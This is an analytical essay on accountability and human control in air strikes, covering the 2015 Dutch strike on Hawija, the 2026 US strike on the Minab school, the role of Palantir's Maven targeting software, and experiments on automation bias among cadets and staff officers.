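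The Dutch received many such targets because they had the Small Diameter Bomb, a precise 250-pound weapon designed to spare civilians by limiting damage to nearby buildings. The Americans were the only other coalition members who had it. From October 2014 until the Dutch first used the bomb on 1 May 2015, 36 per cent of their attacks were in built-up areas. Over the next fourteen months the share was 67 per cent.

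Lieutenant General James Terry, the coalition's commander in Kuwait, had final approval. US Central Command in Florida had passed him that authority in late January 2015. He therefore held command over the decision to strike, and under the doctrine it was his job to consider what the stored explosives might do.

### The red card holder

A country that lends aircraft to a coalition usually keeps a veto over their use, and an officer called the red card holder exercises it. The Dutch holder checked each planned strike against the law of war and the Dutch rules of engagement. He could refuse a strike or ask for changes, and the Dutch side had the time of the Hawija attack changed. If he refused, Dutch aircraft would not take part, but the coalition could still give the strike to another country.

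The commander of the Dutch detachment in Jordan formally held the red card. He delegated it to two pilots at the air operations centre in Qatar, who arrived on 11 and 18 May 2015. Until then one officer had done the job alone, about 16 hours a day with no days off. The two pilots could accept a strike if the estimate predicted damage to buildings but no civilian deaths. If it predicted any deaths, they had to refuse or consult the detachment commander, who could ask The Hague. At first nobody had written these arrangements down, and the detachment commander had received the zero-casualty limit orally before leaving for Jordan.

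The Netherlands did use its veto. A red card holder told the commission that when the estimate for a proposed strike on a chlorine gas plant predicted civilian deaths, he consulted The Hague and the Netherlands declined. In May 2015 the Dutch also turned down a planned strike after extra video showed civilians near the target. The commission found few documents about the estimate for Hawija, but the pilots' acceptance of the mission implies that the estimate predicted no civilian deaths, unless they first referred the mission up the chain of command.

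The Dutch officers' access to intelligence depended on American goodwill. The United States shares its most sensitive intelligence with the other members of the Five Eyes (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the Netherlands is not a member. By the spring of 2015 the Americans had relaxed the rules somewhat. They let Dutch officers look over their shoulders, read some documents in a corner, and see sharp images of targets that the Dutch might bomb. They also gave the officers extracts with the sources removed. One officer recalled that he could sometimes tell from the Americans' faces what they thought of a matter.

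The Dutch officers could not check the sources or find out what else the Americans knew. Until mid-2016, they had no intelligence specialist who could judge the quality of what they were shown. Their lawyer was in Jordan, because Five Eyes restrictions had originally made a post in Qatar seem pointless. The ministry decided in May to move the lawyer to Qatar, but the transfer took place in late June, after the strike. The detachment commander's delegates therefore saw the target images without a lawyer, and the commander, who had the lawyer, had no secure link for receiving the images.

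Denmark, also outside the Five Eyes, had sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar at the start. A Danish officer told the commission that the Danes usually refused missions because their intelligence officer found the evidence inadequate. The Dutch could have had the same staff, so the Americans were not solely responsible for what the Dutch didn't know.

Once a planned attack was under way, the red card holder could only observe, and he had live pictures only if a drone was available. The pilots knew even less. In planned strikes they often released their bombs from kilometres away, too far to see whether civilians were nearby, and they could not independently assess the intelligence they had received.

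### What the Sorgdrager commission found

In January 2025 the commission reported that the Dutch had bombed Hawija with no intelligence of their own, no means of verifying what the Americans gave them, and no lawyer beside the red card holder, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The ministry had foreseen the difficulty in late 2014 and written doctrine to deal with it, but had changed nothing in practice. The commission also noted that nobody had worked out before the mission what intelligence the Netherlands would need.

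These findings suggest that the Dutch officers were in no position to judge the risk, but other findings suggest that they knew enough to refuse. NL Times' *Dutch airstrike in Hawija took deliberate risks, resulting in civilian deaths* reports the conclusion that the attack involved calculated risks. A later NL Times article adds that the military knew the large quantity of explosives at the site could cause significant civilian casualties. The Dutch could not have known about four trucks of TNT, if there were any, but the danger of bombing a bomb factory beside a residential district was clear without secret intelligence.

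Joop goes further and claims that the Americans warned the Netherlands of a high risk of civilian casualties and that the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, and her officials ignored the warning. The CIA made its comment while vetting the target for the Americans, and the Dutch joined the process later and saw only part of the intelligence, so the comment does not establish either claim.

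The commission also sharply criticised what ministers told parliament. On 23 June 2015 they wrote that, as far as they then knew, Dutch air strikes in Iraq had caused no civilian casualties, although officials had briefed Hennis on the Hawija strike two weeks earlier. Hennis also told MPs that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks. The commission rejected this, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025), because the pilots released the weapons from a distance and had no say in the matter.

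The first Dutch report after the attack contributed to the silence about civilian harm. The form asked only whether there was a suspicion of such harm, but the detachment commander ticked "no" because he had seen no "hard evidence". His answer kept other checks from starting. According to NL Times, the pilots had seen the enormous explosion and did suspect civilian casualties.

A Dutch F-16 filmed the site the morning after the bombing. The ministry told the commission that the video had been overwritten, but it turned up at a military base in March 2025, two months after the commission's report was published. It showed the industrial zone "completely wiped out" and heavy damage to the surrounding homes. The detachment commander, by then a senior ministry official, had told the commission that the video showed no severe damage to residential areas, according to NL Times. The ministry ordered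 a separate inquiry into his conduct and received the result in December 2025, according to Ministerie van Defensie's *Nederlandse wapeninzet 2-3 juni 2015 Hawija, Irak* (2026). The commission sharpened its conclusions and added an addendum to its report in January 2026.

### The government's response and the courts

In March 2025 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, accepted all the commission's recommendations and apologised for the harm to civilians. He admitted that the Netherlands had sent too few staff and that parliament should have been told immediately about the suspected deaths. According to Just Security, his ministry plans to ask its usual military partners for a "Letter of Intent" that sets out, before a joint operation, how they will report civilian casualties. In January 2026 he apologised in person in Hawija.

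Compensation remains in dispute. The ministry has paid for projects in the city, which the commission judged too little and too late, but it refuses to pay individual victims. Brekelmans's successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, defended this in June 2026, telling MPs that individual payments could set a precedent and would be hard to distribute fairly. According to Metro's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026), the ministry holds that the strike was lawful and the state is not liable. The American investigation had also found that the strike complied with the law of war.

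The ministry responded differently to a Dutch air strike in Mosul in March 2016, which probably killed seven civilians. The coalition had identified the target as an Islamic State headquarters, but the building was probably residential. Blik op Nieuws' *Excuses Nederland voor luchtaanval Mosul 2016 waarbij 7 burgers omkwamen* reports that Yeşilgöz offered the relatives an apology and money because, in hindsight, the building had not been a legitimate target. The Dutch had had no reason to doubt the coalition's intelligence. The state is thus willing to pay relatives in Mosul, where its officers could not have known of the danger, but not in Hawija, where, according to its own commission, they knew. This follows from the ministry's focus on whether the target was legitimate, but the families in Hawija are unlikely to find it fair.

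The prosecutors examined the strike in 2016 and 2017 but brought no criminal charges. Victims and relatives have sued the Dutch state, and their case was still pending in January 2026, according to Joop. Their lawyer, Liesbeth Zegveld, considers the case of Azhar Jaloud a useful precedent. Jaloud, an Iraqi, died in 2004 when Dutch and possibly Iraqi soldiers fired on a car at a checkpoint. A court in The Hague held that the state shared liability even if an Iraqi bullet had killed him, because the Iraqi soldiers were under Dutch authority. NRC's *Staat moet Iraaks gezin 40.000 euro betalen* (2020) reports that the court set the state's share at 30 per cent in 2020.

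Zegveld argues that in both cases the state tried to shift liability to Iraq and that the court did not allow it. The Jaloud precedent helps her against that defence, but it concerned foreigners under Dutch authority, whereas at Hawija Dutch pilots flew under a foreign commander. Nobody disputes that the pilots dropped the bombs, so the victims' harder task is to show that accepting the mission was unlawful.

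### Ekelhof's argument and the case against it

Hennis looked for control in the cockpit, and many people do the same when they discuss autonomous weapons. They call for meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand a weapon's use and be able to intervene in it well enough to answer for it, and they look for that person at the moment of release. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018) argues that any analysis of human control should start from how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. People shape a strike at every step of that process, so control is spread across it, and whoever releases the weapon may have little.

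The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) makes the same argument with the example of an F-16 pilot who attacks a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. The pilot flies to a point others have chosen, and the bombs steer themselves to coordinates others have measured. Anyone who looked only at what happens in the cockpit would have to conclude that an ordinary crewed air strike lacks meaningful human control.

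Hawija fits this description closely. People in Virginia, Qatar and Kuwait made the decisions that mattered, and Hennis's mistake gave MPs confidence in a safeguard that did not exist. But who has control also depends on the mission. In October 2014 a Dutch pilot had already released a bomb when two unidentified vehicles appeared near the target, and he steered it away to empty ground. He could do this because he was supporting ground troops at close range with a laser-guided bomb. A satellite-guided bomb cannot be diverted like this.

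Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, starts from similar premises but draws a bolder conclusion, that weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations, provided that people follow steps like NATO's and still decide when and how to use them. The Dutch approach to autonomous weapons also relies on decisions made before launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) find that approach deeply problematic to the extent that it leaves a weapon unrestrained after launch, especially among civilians.

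Their concern applies to the vehicles of October 2014, but being able to divert the bombs would probably not have saved anyone at Hawija. The danger was inside the building, so the pilot would have seen no new reason to divert them.

A broader objection to Ekelhof is that when everyone has partial control, perhaps no one can prevent the harm. At Hawija the analysts identified the factory, the planners calculated the effects of the bombs, and the Dutch officers compared the result with their limit. Each could do their part competently without asking what would happen if the factory blew up. Because so many people had contributed, it was also hard to say afterwards whose fault the deaths were, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

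But several people could have stopped the strike. Terry could have withheld approval, and he had far better access to American intelligence than the Dutch did. The Dutch could at least have kept their own aircraft out of it, as they had with the chlorine plant. Ekelhof is therefore right that control was spread across the process, and the objection is wrong in its strict form. It applies better to the red card holders, who had a full veto but only part of the information they needed to use it well. Even they knew that the target was full of explosives and that their limit was zero, which was reason enough to consult The Hague.

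A better role description could have made that consultation compulsory. It could also have required every estimate to state which dangers it left out, and barred the red card holder from accepting a strike without a lawyer and an intelligence specialist at hand. These rules might have prevented the deaths at Hawija, where the danger was known, but they might not have helped in Mosul, where the ministry's investigators found no breach of procedure and the coalition had misidentified the building.

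## The 2026 Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, American forces attacking Minab, in southern Iran, hit a primary school during lessons. They were working from their own country's intelligence, whereas the Dutch officers who accepted the Hawija mission in 2015 could see only part of the American intelligence behind it. An American analyst had reportedly noticed years before the strike that the Minab site had changed, but the observation never reached the main database that planners used for targeting. Some staff reportedly expected their AI-assisted software to catch such errors.

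### The strike and the death toll

The attack came on the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. According to Military Times, the Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg News report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey building and its grounds. *Do not forget Minab*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, counts at least three.

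There is no final count of the dead. The Minab prosecutor gave the most detailed figure in April, listing 156 people: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reproduces the list. The American outlet Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, also counted at least 156 dead, according to *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (WBOI, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Gulf News) repeats that figure. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

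UN investigators attribute at least 178 civilian deaths to this strike and another American strike the same day, which hit a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. They attribute 22 of these deaths to the Lamerd strike, which leaves 156 for the school, so they seem to have accepted the prosecutor's total.

### What is established and what rests on anonymous officials

American responsibility is well established, although the US government has not publicly accepted it. President Trump once blamed Iran, without evidence. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to the United States. Its journalists had also used satellite images and verified videos to show that a precision strike damaged the school at about the time of the attacks on the naval base. A US official confirmed the preliminary finding to The Washington Post, whose report,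 published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

On 17 September the UN Human Rights Council's independent fact-finding mission published conclusions that fit this explanation. According to Gulf News, the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. If this is right, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and the mistake was in choosing it as a target.

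How that happened is much less certain. Bloomberg's main sources are anonymous officials who took part in a Pentagon investigation that began in March and remains unpublished. They told Bloomberg they could share only some of what they knew, and they may have had reasons to stress some failures over others. Several outlets that later described the same chain of errors were summarising Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little evidence. The other main source is Palantir, the American company that makes the targeting software, the Maven Smart System.

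| Claim | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Videos, satellite images, the preliminary US inquiry, the UN mission | Firm |
| The site had looked like a school for years | Satellite images that several organisations examined | Firm |
| The school building was the aim point | The UN mission, and early reports of an error on the target list | Fairly firm |
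| An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 | Bloomberg's officials | One line of reporting |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old information | Bloomberg's officials | One line of reporting, with no known reason for the expectation |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Bloomberg's officials; a Pentagon inspector general found wider staff losses | Partly supported |
| The software was not at fault | Palantir | The word of an interested party |

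### How an old label became a target

The school's land had once been part of the naval base. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had labelled the building a legitimate military target, and that the label dated from that earlier use. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters found that the school also had its own website and was active on social media.

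In 2019, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, an American analyst detected changes at the site and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. In a headline, The Decoder describes these remarks as a note that the site was a school, but the Los Angeles Times article mentions only modifications. The old label stayed in the database for at least six more years.

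In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. It passed the later stages of review. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the site's military classification remained high throughout.

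At least six kinds of people have traditionally handled a target in this process: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare targets for attack), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. If each independently caught half of all wrong targets, only one in 64 of those targets would get through. But the checks are not independent when they all rely on the same record. A lawyer who finds "naval facility" in the file assesses the legality of bombing a naval facility, and a commander who sees the lawyer's approval has even less reason to doubt that description. The two Patriot batteries of 2003 reinforced each other's mistake in much the same way.

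Imagery specialists were best placed to catch the error because they could look at the site itself. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it is unclear whether anyone asked to have current satellite pictures compared with older ones. Without that comparison, Semafor reports, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

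### What Maven did and what people did

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, and its users can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping within one program. At US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, it sat between the incoming intelligence and the later stages of review. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and check how they fitted an operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes.

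Accounts differ on how large a role the software played in choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts may describe the same work, since either description could fit a list that software ranks and an officer accepts.

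None of the accounts shows software deciding by itself to attack a school. The wrong label was years old when it entered Maven. The software may have moved the site up the target list, and it certainly helped staff work through the list faster. People applied the label, failed to correct it, set the pace, approved the target and launched the missiles. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

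American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long anyone studied the school, because the reviews took place beforehand and many people could work on different targets at once. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* reports that staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets within a few days, although they had previously had weeks or months for such work. The share of that time they spent on Minab is not public.

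A longer target list is likely to contain more mistakes, even if nobody rushes. If 99.5 per cent of classifications were correct, a list of 1,000 targets would still contain about five errors.

### Who was supposed to check the record

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a potential target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

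These statements can all be true. Palantir may be right about its contract, even if the staff worked as though the software were checking for them. The company's denial also leaves many questions unanswered, because software can meet its contract's requirements and still display a years-old label as current. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa, but their job is to keep the software running.

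After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently feasible, and Maven seems to have lacked it in February. It is unknown whether anyone in the Pentagon had asked for it earlier.

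Civilian-harm specialists could have approached the question by starting with the risk to civilians. Their reviews map a target's civilian surroundings, assess who is likely to be there and look for less dangerous ways to attack. The Biden administration had built up teams of these specialists after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the teams. Headcount across several of them fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

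According to officials cited by Bloomberg, no member of that team reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The review had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported a wider decline: staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a platform that managed civilian-harm data had ended, and a senior steering committee no longer met.

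Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. But a specialist mapping the civilians around the naval base would probably have found the school, which had its own website.

Nobody has publicly identified the person or office responsible for making sure the record was current. Two obvious candidates are the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose label it was, and Central Command, which relied on the label to plan an attack. It is not publicly known whether several agencies vetted the site, as they had the Hawija factory. The staff who trusted Maven may have thought the record had already been checked.

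A few written duties, none requiring new technology, might have saved the school. An analyst who noticed that a site had changed could have been required to get the change into the main database and obtain confirmation of the entry. A named officer could have been required to confirm, shortly before an attack, that someone had recently checked each target's classification. Maven's users could have been given a plain statement that the software did not check the age of the intelligence it displayed.

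However, written duties could not have replaced the nine people missing from the civilian-harm team. With more than 1,000 targets to approve in a few days, an officer required to confirm each classification might have signed without looking. The unpublished report may show that such a duty already existed and that somebody neglected it. Minab would then resemble the Black Hawk shootdown, where the surveillance crew was responsible in writing for unknown aircraft but thought the job belonged to others.

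### Distributed agency and the approval button

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and her colleagues study how decision-support systems affect the people who use them. They argue that agency, the capacity to make choices and act on them, is distributed between people and systems. The person who approves a strike chooses from options that the software has already selected, ranked and presented, using categories chosen by its designers and data suppliers. A person may therefore approve every target but have little influence over which targets the software proposes.

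In Ekelhof's account of targeting, many people share control. Bode and her colleagues also give the system a share, because it affects what those people notice and what they think they can safely leave unchecked. Their account does not depend on Maven wanting anything or understanding what a school is.

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems such as Patriot, Bode and Tom Watts proposed three conditions for meaningful control over a particular use of force. The operator must understand how the system works, including its weaknesses, understand the situation well enough, and be able to scrutinise the system's output instead of over-trusting it.

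If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Minab strike met none of the three conditions. Some staff believed Maven performed a check that Palantir says was not part of its function, the reviewers were wrong about what stood on the site, and they had little time to question a classification that everyone else had accepted. A recorded approval would look the same whether or not the conditions were met.

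Witnesses made a similar case in September 2026 before the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Military Times quoted Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She told the commission that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster process also makes it harder to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

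Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He was less interested in how autonomous it is. Statistical systems, he said, can produce very different outputs after small changes in their inputs. That is a danger, but it doesn't seem to be what went wrong at Minab. An out-of-date database entry is an old-fashioned error that an auditor could trace without any knowledge of machine learning.

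The commission had opened the hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison could see the people his soldiers were about to shoot, whereas the people who approved the Minab target depended on the file. But people can look at a target and still misidentify it, as the F-15 pilots did in 1994 before they fired on the Black Hawks.

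Bode's argument explains why the approvals at Minab prove so little. Showing that Maven affected the outcome is harder. In 1999, long before such software existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after target databases that lacked the embassy's new location failed to prevent the strike. Outdated records can therefore lead to deadly mistakes without AI. Maven shared in the choice at Minab only if it changed something, perhaps by moving the site up the list or making the staff less watchful. So far, only the second possibility has much support, which comes from officials cited by Bloomberg.

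### The reply that people decided

American officials have maintained since March that people made the mistake. They told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that it was probably a common kind of wartime human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people rather than AI. At the hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, cautioned against treating AI as the source of every problem. He said it can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Planners needed that help at Minab. He added that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that humans have set.

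The officials are right about who must answer for the strike. Neither a database nor Maven can accept responsibility. People with rank and authority caused most of the failures that Bloomberg's sources described. The administration compressed the planning, Hegseth cut the civilian-harm teams, and someone decided to leave the remaining staff out of the planning. If the Pentagon blamed the software for the deaths, it would benefit these people and anyone who had neglected to update the record. Officials could escape blame this way just as easily as operators could be blamed for a machine's failures, which was Elish's worry.

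The reply proves much less about control. A final approval shows that an authorised person agreed to a strike, so investigators know whom to question, but it does not show that this person had any practical way to discover the error. The person might give the same approval after studying recent photographs for an hour or after glancing at a label.

Investigators could tell these apart with other evidence, such as what the reviewers had on their screens, how old that information was, how long they spent on it and how often they had rejected a target. If a reviewer had accepted all of the last 1,000 recommendations, investigators could fairly suspect that he was exercising very little control. His next approval would be better evidence of control if he had rejected 30 of them and given reasons. Nobody outside the Pentagon has such figures for Minab. Feldstein told the commission that the Pentagon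 should collect data on whether AI-assisted systems identify targets correctly, and he asked to what extent it was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

Klasing proposed a smaller reform. The law already requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on civilian casualties, and she wanted those reports to state whether AI had played a part. Minab fits an observation by Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments.

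The two arguments are compatible, because Bode and her colleagues describe how control was exercised, while the officials describe who held command. If the officials are right that humans decided, the government should be able to identify those people and make them explain their decisions.

### Who has answered for the strike

Cooper commanded the forces that carried out the attack and also ordered the investigation into it. In May he promised Congress transparency. On 14 July, Trump said on Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to explain the strike.

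The UN mission found that the United States had not met its duty to take every feasible step to check that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime. Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, according to Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown*, but the mission's findings did not depend on whether the attack was intentional.

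The phrase "beyond negligence" matters because the judges in the Galić case held that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have to show what a particular person knew about the site. The 2019 remarks might help prosecutors if they could show that the person had access to the system where the remarks were stored. The mission's report is not binding, and the State Department said that it gave the findings no credibility.

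Most of the pressure inside the United States has come from Congress. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported new demands for the findings. In September, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, one article of which linked the strike to his cuts in civilian protection.

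Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). By mid-November the Pentagon had apparently neither released it nor announced any disciplinary action. Meanwhile, Palantir was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026).

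The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the 30 days would not begin until the Pentagon declared the report finished. For months, officials have described the investigation as nearly complete, but the Pentagon says it is still going on.

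## Experiments on commanders and staffs working with AI

The approval of a real strike such as Minab seldom shows whether the person who gave it checked the software's work. In an experiment, researchers can give people a wrong recommendation on purpose and count how many accept it, as they have done with members of the public and army cadets. The US Army and Air Force have also tried out AI with staff officers and air battle managers in simulated wars.

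### Whether people check the machine's advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence may have made the second kind of error. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to think it more reliable than their own judgement. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes showed this aversion in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the Aegis combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

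In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had earlier tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised on five pictures, with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, whose features were partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, the researchers gave them a recommendation and said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. Participants could then keep or change their answer. Whether the advice was correct varied at random.

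Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence. They suggest that people who know a little about AI trust it too readily, and that people who know more have learned when to question it. The drop among those with the most background rests on relatively few people, because three-quarters of the participants scored in about the bottom third of the scale for AI background.

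Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, however. When a person and a machine disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly, one of them must be right. Suppose the person is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The chance that the machine is right when they disagree is then

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This is more than one half whenever *q* is greater than *p*, so the person should defer to the machine if it is more reliable. The average participant identified 53 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, barely better than guessing. If the machine were right 90 per cent of the time, it would be right in 89 per cent of its disagreements with such a person. But the participants knew only how much testing the adviser had undergone, not how often it was right. Since the researchers had randomised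 the advice, it was probably right about half the time, no better than guessing.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison used only the easier pictures, in which a careful person could check the AI's answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and AI background estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

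The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time if it had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent if it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (The article's tables give overall rates of switching about twice as high as its text does, but in both the cadets switched less.)

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. They suggest that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to take good advice. The figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, although the article says it covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. At the easier level, 236 cadets made 1,180 identifications, about 44 per cent of them (519) with AI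 advice, and the analysis covers 516 trials. If it does include trials in which the AI agreed, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

The lower rate of automation bias is more credible, but West Point's training may not be the cause. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the public's 52 per cent, although the statistical model adjusted for this. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap does not matter because the task had not changed, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

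The test resembles the job of an operator who identifies aircraft alone, and it reveals less about a commander who relies on a staff. The time limit was tighter than the minute or so that the Patriot crews had in 2003, but the stakes were trivial. Cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course for a survey that typically took 12 minutes. Ten trials are also too few to produce the complacency that builds up over months of correct results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore check an army's software less as it improves.

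### A staff that kept to a flawed plan

Staff officers usually ask AI for something harder to check than the identity of an aircraft. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team at the US Army War College that asked for a plan during a wargame about the Pacific in July 2025. The wargame was part of a course for the staffs of the Army's regional headquarters. The team had access to Donovan, Scale AI's system, which ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network.

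Because of problems in earlier games, the organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this only after thirty minutes of play, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

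Anchoring occurs when a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. It is harder to guard against than a single wrong answer, because people build on a plan, and abandoning it means discarding their own work as well as the software's output. A commander who receives the finished plan may never learn that its main idea came from software. The commander's approval is then a poor check, especially if the staff no longer remember why they rejected the alternatives, or never considered any.

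In another exercise that month, students on a course for Army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan did not bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the leaps of reasoning that unprecedented situations require, because it predicts from past data. One omission by one model is weak evidence for such a general limit, and the students, who do not have that limit, also left Taiwan out of their proposals. The exercise is also a counterexample to anchoring, since the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation.

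Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential". They do not compare the teams with teams without AI, and human staffs also become attached to bad plans. But the wargame is closer to real command than the aircraft test, because the players had to agree on a plan and live with its consequences in the game. It shows that staff officers can defer to a machine after finding its mistake, but not how often they do.

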